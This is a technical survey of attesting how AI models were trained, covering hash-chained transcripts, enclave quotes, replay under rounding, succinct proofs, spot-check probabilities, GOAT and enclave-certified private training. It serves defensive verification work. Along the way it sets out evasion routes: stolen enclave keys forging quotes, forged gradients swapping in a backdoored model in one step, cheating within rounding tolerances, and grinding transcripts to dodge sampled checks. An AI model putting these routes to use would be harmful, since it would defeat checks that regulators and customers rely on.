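# Attesting AI training runs by combining trusted hardware with cryptographic proofs and replay

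## What a training attestation claims and the tools for checking it

A training attestation is evidence that a particular AI model came from a declared training procedure, run on declared data with a declared amount of computation. The trainer, who runs the training, makes the claim, and the verifier, who may be a customer or a regulator, decides whether to believe it. At present verifiers mostly have to rely on the trainer's word. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to describe their training data, and developers publish "model cards" with similar details, but *VerifiableFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2024) points out that readers have to rely on reputation when deciding whether to trust such statements.

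Publishing a model's weights, data and code is not enough to prove how it was trained. Someone who repeats an open training run usually gets slightly different weights because of how computers round numbers, so they cannot tell whether the original run included a few extra documents. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that a handful of data points is enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour activated by a trigger.

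### The parts of the claim

A strong version of a training attestation claims that a model came from a particular dataset, code and starting point, and nothing else. For the data, a verifier may want to know that a given document was included or that it was excluded. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) supports both kinds of query. Exclusion is harder to show because it requires an account of every update between the starting point and the final weights.

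The code part covers the program and its settings, down to the number format. A trainer could save money by departing from these in many ways. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, test for trainers who drop part of a batch, reuse old gradients (the computed directions of change for the weights) or quietly switch to lower precision. The order of the documents matters too, because changing it changes the weights. Ordinary data loaders change the order when the number of machines changes, so Donaghy and colleagues compute one stream of text from the random seed and the list of files, whatever the size of the cluster.

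The claim also has to apply to the weights that the trainer actually releases or serves. A verifier can then calculate the run's total compute by multiplying the number of steps by the work per step. But even a perfect record of one run cannot show whether the trainer ran something else on other machines, so a verifier who cares about compute needs to know that nothing else ran on the trainer's hardware, as well as that nothing else went into the model.

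### Writing the run down

Before anyone can check a training run, the trainer has to commit to a record of it. A commitment is a short value, usually a cryptographic hash, computed from a large piece of data. Nobody knows how to find two inputs with the same hash, so a trainer who has published one cannot later swap the data undetected. Hashing a random number along with the data stops outsiders from confirming guesses about private data. Hashing billions of weights at every step would be slow on one processor, so the usual method, described in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), is to cut each array into chunks, hash the chunks in parallel on the accelerator, and then hash the list of hashes.

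A training transcript is the ordered record of the run, or of commitments to it. Write θᵢ for the weights before step i, dᵢ for the batch of data, and sᵢ for the optimizer state, meaning the running averages that common training methods carry from step to step. The declared code is a function f that turns (θᵢ, sᵢ, dᵢ) into (θᵢ₊₁, sᵢ₊₁). With C for a commitment and H for a hash function, each step leaves a record, and each record goes into a chain:

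rᵢ = ( C(θᵢ), C(sᵢ), C(dᵢ), C(θᵢ₊₁), C(sᵢ₊₁) )

hᵢ = H( hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ )

Liu and Sharma's records have this form, with a signature on every link. The last h depends on everything before it, so deleting, inserting or reordering a step afterwards changes the final value. A verifier can also check that the weights and optimizer state at the end of one record match those at the start of the next. If the records left out the optimizer state, a cheater could hide changes there, and no one could restart the run from the middle.

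The chain cannot show that the steps are genuine. A trainer can invent a batch and the weights that supposedly came out of it, then hash both correctly. A separate check must establish that f really leads from one state to the next, either at every step or at a few that the verifier picks at random after the trainer has committed. Enclaves, replay and succinct proofs are three ways to do this.

### Enclaves: from measurement to certificate

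An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* states that the aim is to protect code and data even when an attacker controls the operating system. Intel's SGX isolates part of a single program, while its newer TDX isolates a whole virtual machine.

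Attestation starts with a measurement, a hash of the enclave's initial contents. For TDX, IETF's *TDX EAT profile* (2024) defines the main measurement as covering the virtual machine's initial contents. Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* guide describes the remaining steps. Software inside the virtual machine requests a report from the hardware. The report holds the measurement and a small field that the software fills in, for instance with a public key or a random number from the verifier that proves the report is fresh. A special enclave on the same machine, the quoting enclave, checks that the report was made locally and signs it, and the signed report is called the quote.

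The verifier follows certificates from the signing key up to a root certificate that belongs to Intel, which establishes that a genuine Intel processor produced the quote. They then compare the measurement with the hash of the program they expected and read the message field. (They must also check that the platform has current security patches, which later sections take up.)

All of this depends on one signing key staying secret. In SGX the key is held in the quoting enclave's memory, and Guo and colleagues stress that an attacker who can only read that memory, for example through a side channel such as cache timing, can steal the key and sign false quotes.

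### Why a quote is not yet a training claim

If the key is safe and the measurement matches, the verifier knows which program the enclave loaded but not what it did afterwards. The same program can train on a different dataset or stop after fewer rounds, and the host can replace the resulting file once it leaves the enclave. Guo and colleagues call this kind of evidence static. The measurement usually leaves out the dataset, which may not even be available at launch, and an auditor would have to repeat the training to connect the quote to a particular model. TDX helps a little because, according to enclaive's *Attestation Report*, it has four registers for run-time measurements in addition to the one for launch, but these can hold only what the software inside was written to put there.

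One remedy is to have the training program record what it did in the message field. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) does this with SGX. Its enclave hashes the dataset while reading it, so that the host cannot substitute another copy between the check and the use, then trains the model and hashes the result. The quote carries a hash that binds the finished model to its architecture, dataset and training configuration. A verifier who has read the program and knows that it emits such a quote only after that training can infer the claim.

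Laminator adds very little time to training because a quote takes the same few hundredths of a second however long the run was. It added 0.12 seconds to a run of about 59 hours that trained a small text classifier. The highest overhead was 0.32%, on a model that trains in about 11 seconds. These figures exclude the overhead of running inside an enclave. The experiments also used ordinary processors and models with at most 14.7 million parameters, so they provide little evidence about large models on GPUs, the graphics processors that do most AI training.

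VerifiableFL separately attests each operation in federated learning, where several data owners train on their own machines and a central party merges the results, so many parties could cheat. Every operation produces a signed record with hashes of its inputs, code and outputs. An auditor links the records by matching one operation's output hash to another's input hash, which produces a graph of the whole computation. The graph will be missing a link if somebody altered a model in transit, and will have the wrong shape if a participant skipped the step that adds privacy noise. VerifiableFL reduced training throughput by less than 12%.

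The enclaves in this design, which Guo and colleagues call exclaves, hold no secrets. The signing key stays in a separate security processor, so reading the enclave's memory doesn't help a forger. The design instead relies on that processor and assumes that nobody physically extracts its key. It also needs firmware changes that only the manufacturer can make, so the prototype uses a substitute on existing AMD hardware, with somewhat weaker guarantees. Each record shows only that the operation happened at least once. The "nothing else" part of the claim depends on tracing the graph without gaps from the final model back to the start.

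### Replay and the trouble with rounding

Replay needs no special hardware. The verifier loads the committed state from before a step, runs the declared code on the committed batch, and compares the hash of the result with the next commitment. If the result is identical bit for bit, the hashes match and the step passes.

The results of a training run and its replay often differ, even when everyone is honest. Computers store most numbers in floating point, with a fixed number of significant digits, and round after nearly every operation, so the order of a sum affects its result. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. In another example, adding eight numbers that should cancel to zero in different orders produced 102 different totals.

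GPUs split long sums across thousands of lanes, and the split depends on the chip model, the batch size and the number of GPUs. Thinking Machines repeated one matrix multiplication a thousand times on one GPU and got identical bits each time. But some operations vary from run to run because they add partial results in whatever order the cores finish. These include a common method for computing attention's gradients during training (the backward pass).

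Donaghy and colleagues distinguish deterministic computations, which repeat exactly on the same machine, from reproducible ones, which repeat exactly on different machines. Reproducibility is much harder to achieve because chips also differ in whether they round once or twice when multiplying and adding, in how they treat numbers very close to zero, and in the random numbers they draw from the same seed. They address this by imposing the same conventions on every machine.

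Making training repeatable adds more overhead when results must match across different hardware. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports about 2% overhead for repeatability on an unchanged setup with the training library Megatron Core, while the cross-hardware method of *OPEN-1B* takes 5.2 to 6.8 times as long as ordinary training. CertiSum's own method relies on 4-bit numbers having so few digits that their products can often be added without rounding, which makes the sum the same in any order. It checks when this holds and recomputes the remaining cases exactly. Over 200 steps, it trained an 8-billion-parameter model to identical bits on AMD and NVIDIA chips. On larger inputs, it added 11.8–60.5% to the time of each step. This is a large improvement over OPEN-1B's method, but it has been shown only for one number format and short runs. *Hawkeye* (2026) requires no changes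 to training. It reproduces the GPU's matrix multiplications bit for bit on an ordinary processor, provided the verifier knows which GPU the trainer used.

The alternative is to set a numerical tolerance, a limit on how far a replay may differ from the transcript and still pass. *TAO* (2025) sets a limit for each type of operation, combining theoretical rounding bounds with measured errors. Su and colleagues run the same honest training on different GPUs, measure how far the gradients diverge, and set the limit at the edge of that range. Under fixed settings, this limit rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest intervals.

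However, any tolerance gives a dishonest trainer some room to cheat. *ReplayAudit* (2026) rejects tolerances because a trainer can stay within the limit at every step and still steer the model over many steps. Su and colleagues tested an attacker who knows the limit and pushes as hard as it allows, and the attacks failed in every setting they tried. This result is encouraging, but it covers only the attacks they tested, and they put tampering with the optimizer state out of scope. Exact replay seems clearly preferable where it is practical.

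### Succinct proofs and their present cost

A succinct proof lets the verifier check a training run without trusting a chip or rerunning the computation. The trainer translates the computation into a large system of equations over whole numbers with wraparound, then proves that they know values satisfying all of them. Much of the work is proving that long sums are correct, because each entry of a matrix product is a long sum. A standard protocol called sumcheck handles a sum of 2ⁿ terms in n rounds. In each round, the verifier sends a random challenge, and the trainer must give an answer consistent with the earlier rounds. A trainer who claims a false total has only a tiny chance of doing this.

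The two most important properties of a cryptographic proof are soundness and zero knowledge, which Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) define in *zkLLMPoT*. Soundness means that a cheating prover with realistic computing power has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted. Zero knowledge means that the proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement, so the weights and data can stay private. A proof can be succinct without hiding anything, and Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) complain in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that the blockchain industry often says "zero-knowledge" when it means only succinct. Even with both properties, a proof can show that a committed dataset went into the model, but not that its documents are what the trainer says they are.

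Checking a proof takes seconds at most, but producing one takes much longer. The survey *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports 122 to 249 seconds to prove one fine-tuning step on models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, roughly a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that rate, a modest run of 1,000 steps needs 34 to 69 hours of proving, even though this kind of training changes only a small add-on to the model and so takes less computation than full training. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) has the fastest result, 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step, but the survey lists its model size as not reported, which makes it hard to compare with the others. If the thousandfold ratio carried over to full pretraining, a one-month run would take the same cluster about 83 years to prove. Because that is impractical, designers look for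 ways to do most of the verification with enclaves or replay and use proofs only where they matter most.

Another way to reduce the computation is to prove less. zkLLMPoT proves a finished model's test score rather than its training steps, despite the phrase "proof of training" in its title. The trainer commits to the finished checkpoint, the auditor then picks some test text, and the trainer proves what score the committed weights get on it. However long the training run was, this takes 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds at 13 billion, counting only the main operations. That may be all a verifier needs to answer a question about what a model can do. But the proof does not show where the model came from, and a model that had also trained on undeclared documents could pass the same test.

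## How two checks combine

A thief can steal an enclave's signing key, a replay can miss the step that mattered, and a proof system can have a bug in its code. Because these weaknesses differ, it seems natural to use two methods so that one can work when the other fails. The added safety depends on how the verifier uses the two results.

### Both, either, or one inside the other

Say that a check fails when it lets a false claim through. Suppose that an enclave fails with probability 5% and a succinct proof with probability 1%, and that the failures are independent. (The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds for others.)

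If the verifier requires both checks to pass, a cheating trainer has to beat both, and the probability of that is 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.05%. If the verifier accepts either check, the trainer only has to beat one, and the probability rises to 1 − 0.95 × 0.99, or 5.95%, which is worse than using the enclave alone.

The two checks can also be nested. For example, a trainer might keep a quote private and publish a succinct proof that the quote is valid. The proof shows only that the quote passes verification. Someone who has stolen the enclave's key can forge a quote with a valid signature, and a sound proof will confirm it. A bug in the proof system would also be enough by itself to defeat the nested check, so the probability of failure is again 5.95%. Designers nest checks for reasons other than added protection, such as hiding the quote or reducing the computation needed to verify it.

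Checks also reject some honest work. If the enclave wrongly rejects 3% of honest claims and the proof 2%, the arrangements compare like this:

| Arrangement | False claim passes | Honest claim rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both required | 0.05% | 4.94% |
| Either suffices | 5.95% | 0.06% |
| One nested in the other | 5.95% | 4.94% |

Requiring a run to pass two checks can cause more honest runs to be rejected. In *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), the verifier applies a statistical test to the gradients that the trainer reports and replays ten random segments of the run. On a small image classifier, the replay wrongly rejected about 3% of honest runs, and the two checks together rejected 4.4%. The statistical test caught almost nothing that the replay missed, so the replay alone scored slightly better overall.

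A verifier can also mix the arrangements. Base, a blockchain that settles its records on Ethereum, must show that those records are correct before users can withdraw money. It began combining enclaves with zero-knowledge proofs in May 2026, according to The Defiant's *Base Launches Azul Upgrade, Takes Step Toward Stage 2 Decentralization*. Either one can approve a result after seven days, which Base later cut to five, and both together can approve it after one day. During the wait, anyone can dispute an enclave's result with a zero-knowledge proof, which takes precedence. This makes the slow route safer than a plain either-or arrangement, because a false result from a broken enclave is accepted only if nobody disputes it for days.

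Because the fast route needs two approvals, a fault in one check can keep honest results from using it. Shortly before the launch, cgdusek (2026) reported in *rc.28 ZK interval mismatch prevents dual-proof fast finality* that the proving software and the verifying contract on the test network used different settings, so honest results could not get their second proof accepted.

### When both checks share a flaw

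The 0.05% figure assumes that the two checks fail independently. If there is also a 1% chance of a flaw that breaks both at once, such as a bug in software they share, a false claim passes with probability 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0005, or about 1.05%, which is 21 times as high. Under the same assumption, the proof alone would accept a false claim 1.99% of the time. Requiring the enclave as well therefore roughly halves the risk, compared with a 20-fold reduction when the checks fail independently.

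Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin does this kind of calculation in *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense* (2025), for a proof system backed by a committee of eight people, any six of whom can overrule it. He assumes each member has an independent 10% chance of being hacked, corrupt or unavailable, which leaves too few good members to correct a bad proof 3.8% of the time. If the proof system fails 1% of the time, a wrong result gets through about 0.04% of the time. But Buterin warns that the members are not really independent, since they could collude or be compromised by the same hack.

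Buterin's *A simple L2 security and finalization roadmap* explains why two zero-knowledge systems are a poor combination. They often share code, so one bug can break both. An attacker who finds a bug in one can also keep it secret until a bug turns up in the other. Buterin proposes requiring approval from two of three very different methods: a zero-knowledge proof, an enclave, and an open process in which anyone can challenge a result.

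In training attestation, the declared training code is the most obvious thing for two checks to share. If that code contains an unnoticed backdoor, an enclave will run it as written, a replay will reproduce it, and a proof will confirm that it ran correctly.

### The arithmetic of spot-checks

Replays and proofs are expensive, so verifiers usually check only a sample of steps. Suppose that k steps are bad and the verifier checks each step independently with probability p. One bad step escapes with probability 1 − p, and all k escape with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The probability of detection is therefore

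P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The verifier may instead draw exactly s of the run's N steps. There are (N choose s) possible samples, and (N − k choose s) of them contain no bad step, so

P = 1 − (N − k choose s) / (N choose s)

*ReplayAudit* calculates the chance of detection for ten checks in a run of 200 steps. It is 5% with one bad step, 22.83% with five and 40.85% with ten. The simpler formula with p = 5% gives similar values of 5%, 22.62% and 40.13%.

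In the simpler formula, the chance of detection depends on the fraction of steps checked and the number of bad steps, not on the length of the run. If the verifier checks 1% of steps, the chance is 63% with 100 bad steps and 99.3% with 500. This works well against a trainer who skips work to save money, because a worthwhile saving takes many skipped steps, but it misses a backdoor planted in a single step 99% of the time.

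Catching rare tampering by raising the check rate takes many more checks. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) considers compressed model files, where the number of checks needed grows with the ratio of total blocks to altered blocks. A 7-billion-parameter model has about 27 million blocks. To catch one altered block with 90% probability, a verifier would have to check about 24 million of them, so checking every block would take little more work.

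A step that the trainer computed correctly from an already corrupted state does not count as bad, and replaying it alone will not reveal the corruption. But verifiers often have to replay more than the step they drew. If the trainer saved a checkpoint only every five steps, a verifier who draws step 5 has to replay steps 1 to 5. The verifier will therefore find a bad step 1 by drawing any of the five. This requires more replay, but it raises the chance of detection in the 200-step example from 5% to 22.83%.

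Both formulas assume that checking a bad step always exposes it. Nguyen and colleagues tested their version on trainers who skipped the last tenth of the run and invented the records for it. With ten draws, at most 35% of these runs should pass, and between 31% and 49% did, depending on the type of model. The 49% came almost entirely from unlucky draws in a sample of 45 runs. In one case, the verifier drew a partly genuine segment and missed the fabrication because the error fell within the tolerance. If a check exposes a bad step only with probability c, then p in the first formula becomes p × c.

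A verifier can do better than uniform sampling if tampering leaves traces. *ReplayAudit* ranks steps by how unusual the trainer's reported loss and update size are, then spends about 80% of its checks on the top 15%. The experiments used 200-step runs of a 7-billion-parameter model with five bad steps. When the trainer had quadrupled the learning rate at those steps, the number of checks needed for a 90% chance of hitting one fell from 74 with uniform sampling to 19. When the trainer had skipped updates, the number rose to 92 in two runs out of three, because most of the skipped steps did not stand out. These numbers of checks were calculated using knowledge of which steps were bad, which a real verifier would not have. A trainer who knows the ranking rule can also try to report smoother numbers.

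### Why the sample has to come last

A trainer who knows in advance which steps will be checked can do those steps honestly and fake the rest. The verifier therefore has to choose the steps after the trainer has committed to the whole transcript, using randomness that the trainer could not predict. In *ReplayAudit*'s protocol, the verifier acknowledges the final commitment and then takes the next number from a public randomness beacon, a service that publishes unpredictable numbers on a schedule. The verifier hashes this number together with the commitment to choose the steps.

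The trainer must also get only one attempt. Suppose the chance of detection is 99% for each transcript, but the trainer can secretly prepare 100 different transcripts, see which steps it would have to reveal for each, and submit one that would avoid detection. The probability that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Nguyen and colleagues point out a less obvious mistake. To save storage, their protocol reveals some of the draws after each epoch (one pass through the data), so that the trainer can delete checkpoints nobody will need. But the total number of draws is fixed at ten, so once all ten have appeared, the trainer knows it can safely fake the rest of the run. They suggest deciding separately, with a fixed probability, whether to check each segment, so that earlier draws don't help the trainer predict later ones. Liu and Sharma sample individual updates this way.

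### Who checks whom

This arithmetic helps only if the check can catch the party that might cheat. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a paper on verifying answers from commercial AI models, rejects signed receipts because the suspect signs them. An enclave's signature is better, but the verifier must then trust the chip vendor's keys and firmware and the chip's resistance to side channels.

Several designs use an enclave to check work done on a faster, untrusted GPU. *GOAT* (Asvadishirehjini, Kantarcioglu and Malin, 2020) and *Trusting What You Cannot See* both have an enclave replay a sample of the GPU's work. This protects the verifier against the GPU's owner but not against a broken enclave, which would approve anything. The GPU is not a second check, so its failure probability should not be multiplied by the enclave's. A false claim passes if the enclave is broken or if the sample misses every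 bad step. If those probabilities are 5% and 1%, and independent, the chance that a false claim passes is 5.95%. More sampling reduces only the 1%, because someone who has stolen the enclave's key can sign a false result no matter how many steps are sampled.

The protection is different when something outside the enclave checks its output. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (Chan, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that occasionally requires a zero-knowledge proof of a computation an enclave has already signed. Disputes on Base also work this way. The proof checks the computation without relying on the enclave's signature, so it can expose an enclave that signs false results. An operator can cheat undetected only if the enclave is broken and none of the false results are selected for proof. If the chance of a broken enclave is 5% and 1% of results are proved, a single false result passes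 with probability 4.95%, so the proofs hardly help. The probability that 500 false results all pass is about 0.03%.

An outside check looks clearly better where it is possible, but an outsider needs access to the training run to replay it. The auditor in *ReplayAudit* receives the checkpoints and training batches. A company that keeps its weights secret will not hand those over, which is a large part of the appeal of having an enclave do the check. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid the disclosure but require the computing time described earlier.

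### Preventing and punishing

The timing of detection also matters. The enclave in Asvadishirehjini and colleagues' design does not sign the finished model if it finds a deviation, so a customer who insists on a signature never accepts a model that failed a check. In Chan and colleagues' design, the user receives the answer immediately and may act on it. If a check later finds a problem, the operator loses a deposit, but this does not undo what the user did. A waiting period helps. Base holds withdrawals until the dispute period ends, so a successful dispute keeps the money from leaving.

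If a catch can only punish, the punishment has to make cheating a bad bet. Let G be what the trainer gains by cheating undetected, L what they lose if caught, and P the probability of detection. Cheating has a negative expected payoff when

(1 − P) × G < P × L

At the detection rates that *ReplayAudit* gives, the penalty must be more than 19 times the gain when there is one bad step, 3.38 times when there are five, and 1.45 times when there are ten.

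This condition assumes that a trainer who is caught never receives the gain. If they have already sold or used the model, they may keep the gain and pay the penalty out of it. The condition then becomes G < P × L, and the multiples rise to 20, 4.38 and 2.45.

The condition also depends on a penalty that someone can collect and a trainer who weighs it against the gain. That is plausible for a cloud company tempted to skip some work, but much less so for someone who wants a backdoor in a widely used model, because the backdoor may be worth more to them than any deposit they would agree to post. To guard against that trainer, the verifier needs a check that happens before acceptance and has a high chance of catching even a few bad steps.

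## An enclave that rechecks a GPU at random: GOAT and certified private training

In *GINN*, Asvadishirehjini, Kantarcioglu and Malin (2022) trained ResNet34, an image-recognition network, at about 60 images per second on a GPU and about 1.5 per second inside an Intel SGX enclave, some 40 times slower. GINN, which first appeared in 2020 as the preprint GOAT, avoids most of this slowdown by leaving the heavy computation to the GPU and having the enclave redo a random sample of it. A design from September 2026 applies the same idea to training meant to protect personal data.

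### How GOAT runs a training step

A user first checks the enclave's quote and sends it the key to an encrypted dataset. The enclave decrypts the data, confirms that nobody has altered it, gives the GPU a readable copy and chooses the initial weights. Each training step then goes like this:

1. The enclave sends the GPU random seeds, which determine the examples in the batch and any random choices inside the network.
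2. The GPU computes the gradients and returns them.
3. The enclave clips the gradients, cutting back any value outside a narrow range, and uses them to update its own copy of the weights.
4. The enclave saves a snapshot outside its protected memory, with an authentication code that exposes any change by the host.
5. With a fixed probability, the enclave puts the step in a queue for checking.

To check a step, the enclave loads the snapshot taken before that step, regenerates the batch from the seed and recomputes the gradients while the GPU continues with later steps. If every check passes, the enclave signs a hash of the final weights, a version number, the dataset and the user's public key.

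GOAT protects the correctness of the training but not the secrecy of the data, which the GPU's owner can read. Asvadishirehjini and colleagues intend it for tasks such as recognising traffic signs in public photographs, where a backdoor could injure someone but the images are not private. They also assume that the user supplied clean data, since the enclave cannot recognise a poisoned image.

### Freivalds' shortcut

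Most of the computation in a neural network is multiplying matrices. The textbook method needs N³ multiplications for two N × N matrices. To make checks faster, GOAT can use Rusins Freivalds's 1977 test, which checks a product without recomputing it.

Suppose the GPU reports that A × B = C, where all three are N × N matrices. The enclave picks a random vector v and compares A × (B × v) with C × v. This takes three matrix-vector products, each with N² multiplications. When N is 1,000, the test takes 3 million multiplications instead of the billion needed to recompute A × B.

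Here is a small example:

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], A × B = [19 22; 43 50]

Say the GPU returns 51 in place of 50, and the enclave draws v = (1, 2). Then B × v = (17, 23), and multiplying that by A gives (63, 143). The GPU's matrix times v gives (63, 145), so the enclave rejects it. But if the enclave had drawn v = (1, 0), both sides would have come to (19, 43) and the false product would have passed. (The test saves nothing on matrices this small. It takes 12 multiplications, and the full product takes 8.)

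If the enclave draws each entry of v from a set S of |S| values, a false product passes the test with probability at most 1/|S|. Repeating the test k times reduces this bound to 1/|S|ᵏ, which is one in a trillion for a million values and two repeats. Asvadishirehjini and colleagues give a smaller bound, 1/|S|ᵐᵏ, for a step with m matrix products, but it holds only if the GPU falsifies all m. If the GPU falsifies only one, the bound is still 1/|S|ᵏ.

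In practice, the test made checking about 2.2 times as fast on the VGG family of image networks and only about 1.2 times as fast on the ResNet family, far less than the formula suggests. Multiplying matrices is only part of the enclave's work, and because this enclave had only about 92 MB of protected memory, it also spent time encrypting data and swapping it in and out. The test generally helped little on small images because the matrices were already small.

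### How many steps to check

GOAT's Theorem 1 gives the share of steps that the enclave has to check. Let B be the number of steps in the run, b the probability that the GPU corrupts any given step, and D the desired probability of catching at least one corruption. If the enclave checks a fraction p of the steps, it finds nothing wrong with probability (1 − b)ᵖᴮ. This must be at most 1 − D, which leads to

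p > (1/B) × ( log(1 − D) / log(1 − b) − 1 )

The −1 allows for rounding the number of checks up to a whole number. For a run of 100,000 steps and a 99.9% target, the theorem gives the rates in the middle column:

| Corrupted steps | Check rate from Theorem 1 | Check rate for exactly that many |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 (1%) | 0.69% | 0.69% |
| 100 | 6.9% | 6.7% |
| 10 | 69% | 50% |
| 1 | 691% | 99.9% |

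The columns differ because the theorem assumes that each step is corrupted independently at random. With an average of ten corrupted steps, some runs will have only four or five, and these are harder to catch. The right-hand column uses the formula 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ for a trainer who corrupts exactly k steps, which seems the better model of someone who plans the corruption in advance. Under either model, random checking is nearly useless against a trainer who needs to corrupt only one step.

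The 2020 preprint suggests that a 10% check rate is enough when the attacker corrupts five steps in a hundred thousand, but in a run of that length, this rate would catch the attacker only 41% of the time. The 2022 version changes the example to 70 corrupted steps in a million, where a 10% rate catches the attacker with more than 99.9% probability.

### Why each update needs a limit

Ordinary training does allow an attack in a single step. The simplest update rule multiplies the gradient g by a small number η, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weights:

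θᵢ₊₁ = θᵢ − ηg

The GPU supplies the gradient g. An attacker who wants the weights to become θ* can send g = (θᵢ − θ*)/η, and the next weights will be exactly θ*. They could train a backdoored model on another machine and swap it in at the last step, and random checks would usually miss the swap.

Clipping prevents the swap. If the enclave cuts every entry of g to between −c and c, no weight can move by more than ηc in one step. In GOAT's experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, η started at 0.1 and c was 0.0005. Moving a weight by 0.01 would then take at least 200 steps, and checking 3.4% of steps would catch that attacker with 99.9% probability. (This ignores momentum, which carries part of each update over into later ones and so reduces the number of forged steps needed.)

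Asvadishirehjini and colleagues ran more than 600 attacks on three small image datasets to see how many steps it takes to plant a backdoor under clipping. The attacker trained honestly for a while, then mixed images with a trigger pattern into the batches until the backdoor worked, and started again if it faded. In 267 of the attacks, the model did well on both clean and triggered images. Honest training tended to erase a backdoor planted too early, and late in the run the learning rate was usually too low to plant one.

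They also retrained the last five layers of ResNet34 on ten categories from ImageNet, a much larger image collection. With a loose clipping limit of 2, the attack took 280 steps, so the enclave would need to check 2.4% of the run to catch it with 99.9% probability. With a limit of 0.0005, the attack took 2,540 steps and the required check rate fell to 0.27%. But the model's accuracy on clean images also fell, from 71% to 57%, which is a large loss in exchange for fewer checks. On CIFAR-10, limits this tight made little difference to honest training as long as the trainer chose a suitable learning rate.

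These attackers always sent real gradients computed on poisoned images. A forged gradient could have moved the weights much further in each step under the loose limit, so a determined attacker might need fewer than 280 steps.

Asvadishirehjini and colleagues report that GOAT is 2 to 20 times as fast as training wholly inside the enclave. The upper figure seems to come from multiplying a 2.2-fold speedup from Freivalds' test on VGG by a 10-fold speedup from checking a tenth of the steps, rather than from a timed run. They used an Intel Xeon E3-1275 v6, an NVIDIA Quadro P5000 with 16 GB of memory, and network designs from 2014 and 2015, so the results are of little use for predicting GOAT's speed on large language models.

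### Certifying differentially private training

Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, use random checks on language models to support a narrower claim, that the trainer applied differential privacy. Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the finished model. Take two datasets that differ by one record, and any set S of possible models. The training method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

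Pr[first dataset gives a model in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[second dataset gives a model in S] + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowance for failure.

Training with differential privacy usually involves clipping gradients and adding noise. The trainer computes a separate gradient for each example in the batch and scales any gradient longer than a limit C down to length C. The trainer then sums the gradients, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every entry, and divides by the batch size. Clipping limits how much any one person can contribute, and the noise hides that contribution.

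Noise also makes the model worse, which gives the trainer a reason to cheat. In Ge and colleagues' tests, an image network reached 92.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without privacy and 53.5% at ε = 2. A company could skip the noise to get the better model and still advertise it as private.

Random checks suit private training well because the trainer has already promised to clip, which limits the size of each update. In GOAT, tight clipping is an extra restriction that may reduce accuracy.

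The GPU computes the gradients, clips each one to a maximum length of C and sends the enclave their average. An average of vectors no longer than C cannot be longer than C, so the enclave rejects any submission whose length exceeds C by more than 0.01%. It can do this at every step because measuring a vector's length takes very little computation. The enclave then adds the noise, updates the weights and, for a random sample of steps, recomputes the average from the original examples.

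As with any spot-check, the GPU has to commit to its average before the enclave decides whether to check the step. It also has to commit before it learns the noise, because otherwise it could send a gradient that cancels the noise. After the GPU commits, the enclave releases a short random seed. The GPU uses the seed to generate the same noise and apply the same update to its own copy of the weights, so the enclave doesn't have to send the weights back each time.

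As in GOAT, the checks run in the background while training continues. The enclave issues a certificate only after every queued check has passed.

### Rounding errors as a hiding place

Because of rounding, an honest GPU and the enclave still compute slightly different gradients. Clipping can magnify the difference, since a small error in the length of an example's gradient changes how far the GPU scales it down. Ge and colleagues measure the gap as a fraction of the clipping limit:

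z = ‖GPU's average − enclave's average‖ / C

They found that z is tiny on most steps but can be ten times larger on a few. This makes it hard to choose a single tolerance, because one loose enough to allow the rare large gaps would let a cheat alter the other steps too much without being caught.

For RoBERTa, a language model used here to classify text, the largest difference the enclave ever accepts is 0.01185 units, where one unit is a gradient of length C. One RoBERTa run has 14,210 steps, so a trainer who used the full 0.01185 at every step could push the model by a total of 168 units. Ge and colleagues found that one unit of tolerated error moves the model about as far as one completely forged step, so this would be like forging 168 steps without failing a check.

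To prevent this, the enclave sorts the steps it checks into three regions and keeps a ledger for each of the two that it accepts. With the RoBERTa settings, it works like this:

- **Normal:** z is at most 0.0016. The enclave accepts the step and adds z to a running total. If the total goes over 0.088, the run ends.
- **Ambiguous:** z is larger than 0.0016. The enclave recomputes the gradient with 64-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones, in case its own rounding caused the gap. If the new difference is at most 0.01185, it accepts the step and adds one to a counter. The 26th such step ends the run.
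- **Rejected:** the difference is still above 0.01185. The run ends immediately.

The enclave checks only a tenth of the steps, but the trainer cannot tell in advance which ones, so the ledgers are a fair sample of the whole run. If an attacker aims for the ambiguous region at every step, the probability that the counter is still within its limit falls below 4.5% after about 350 steps. By then the attacker has gained at most about 4.1 units.

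The total budget, including what can go undetected in the normal region, is 5.48 units for RoBERTa and 9.50 for GPT-2, an older text-generating model. The probability that a trainer exceeds the budget and still gets a certificate is at most 5%. This bound holds for any strategy for choosing the gradients, provided the trainer commits to each gradient before the enclave decides whether to check it.

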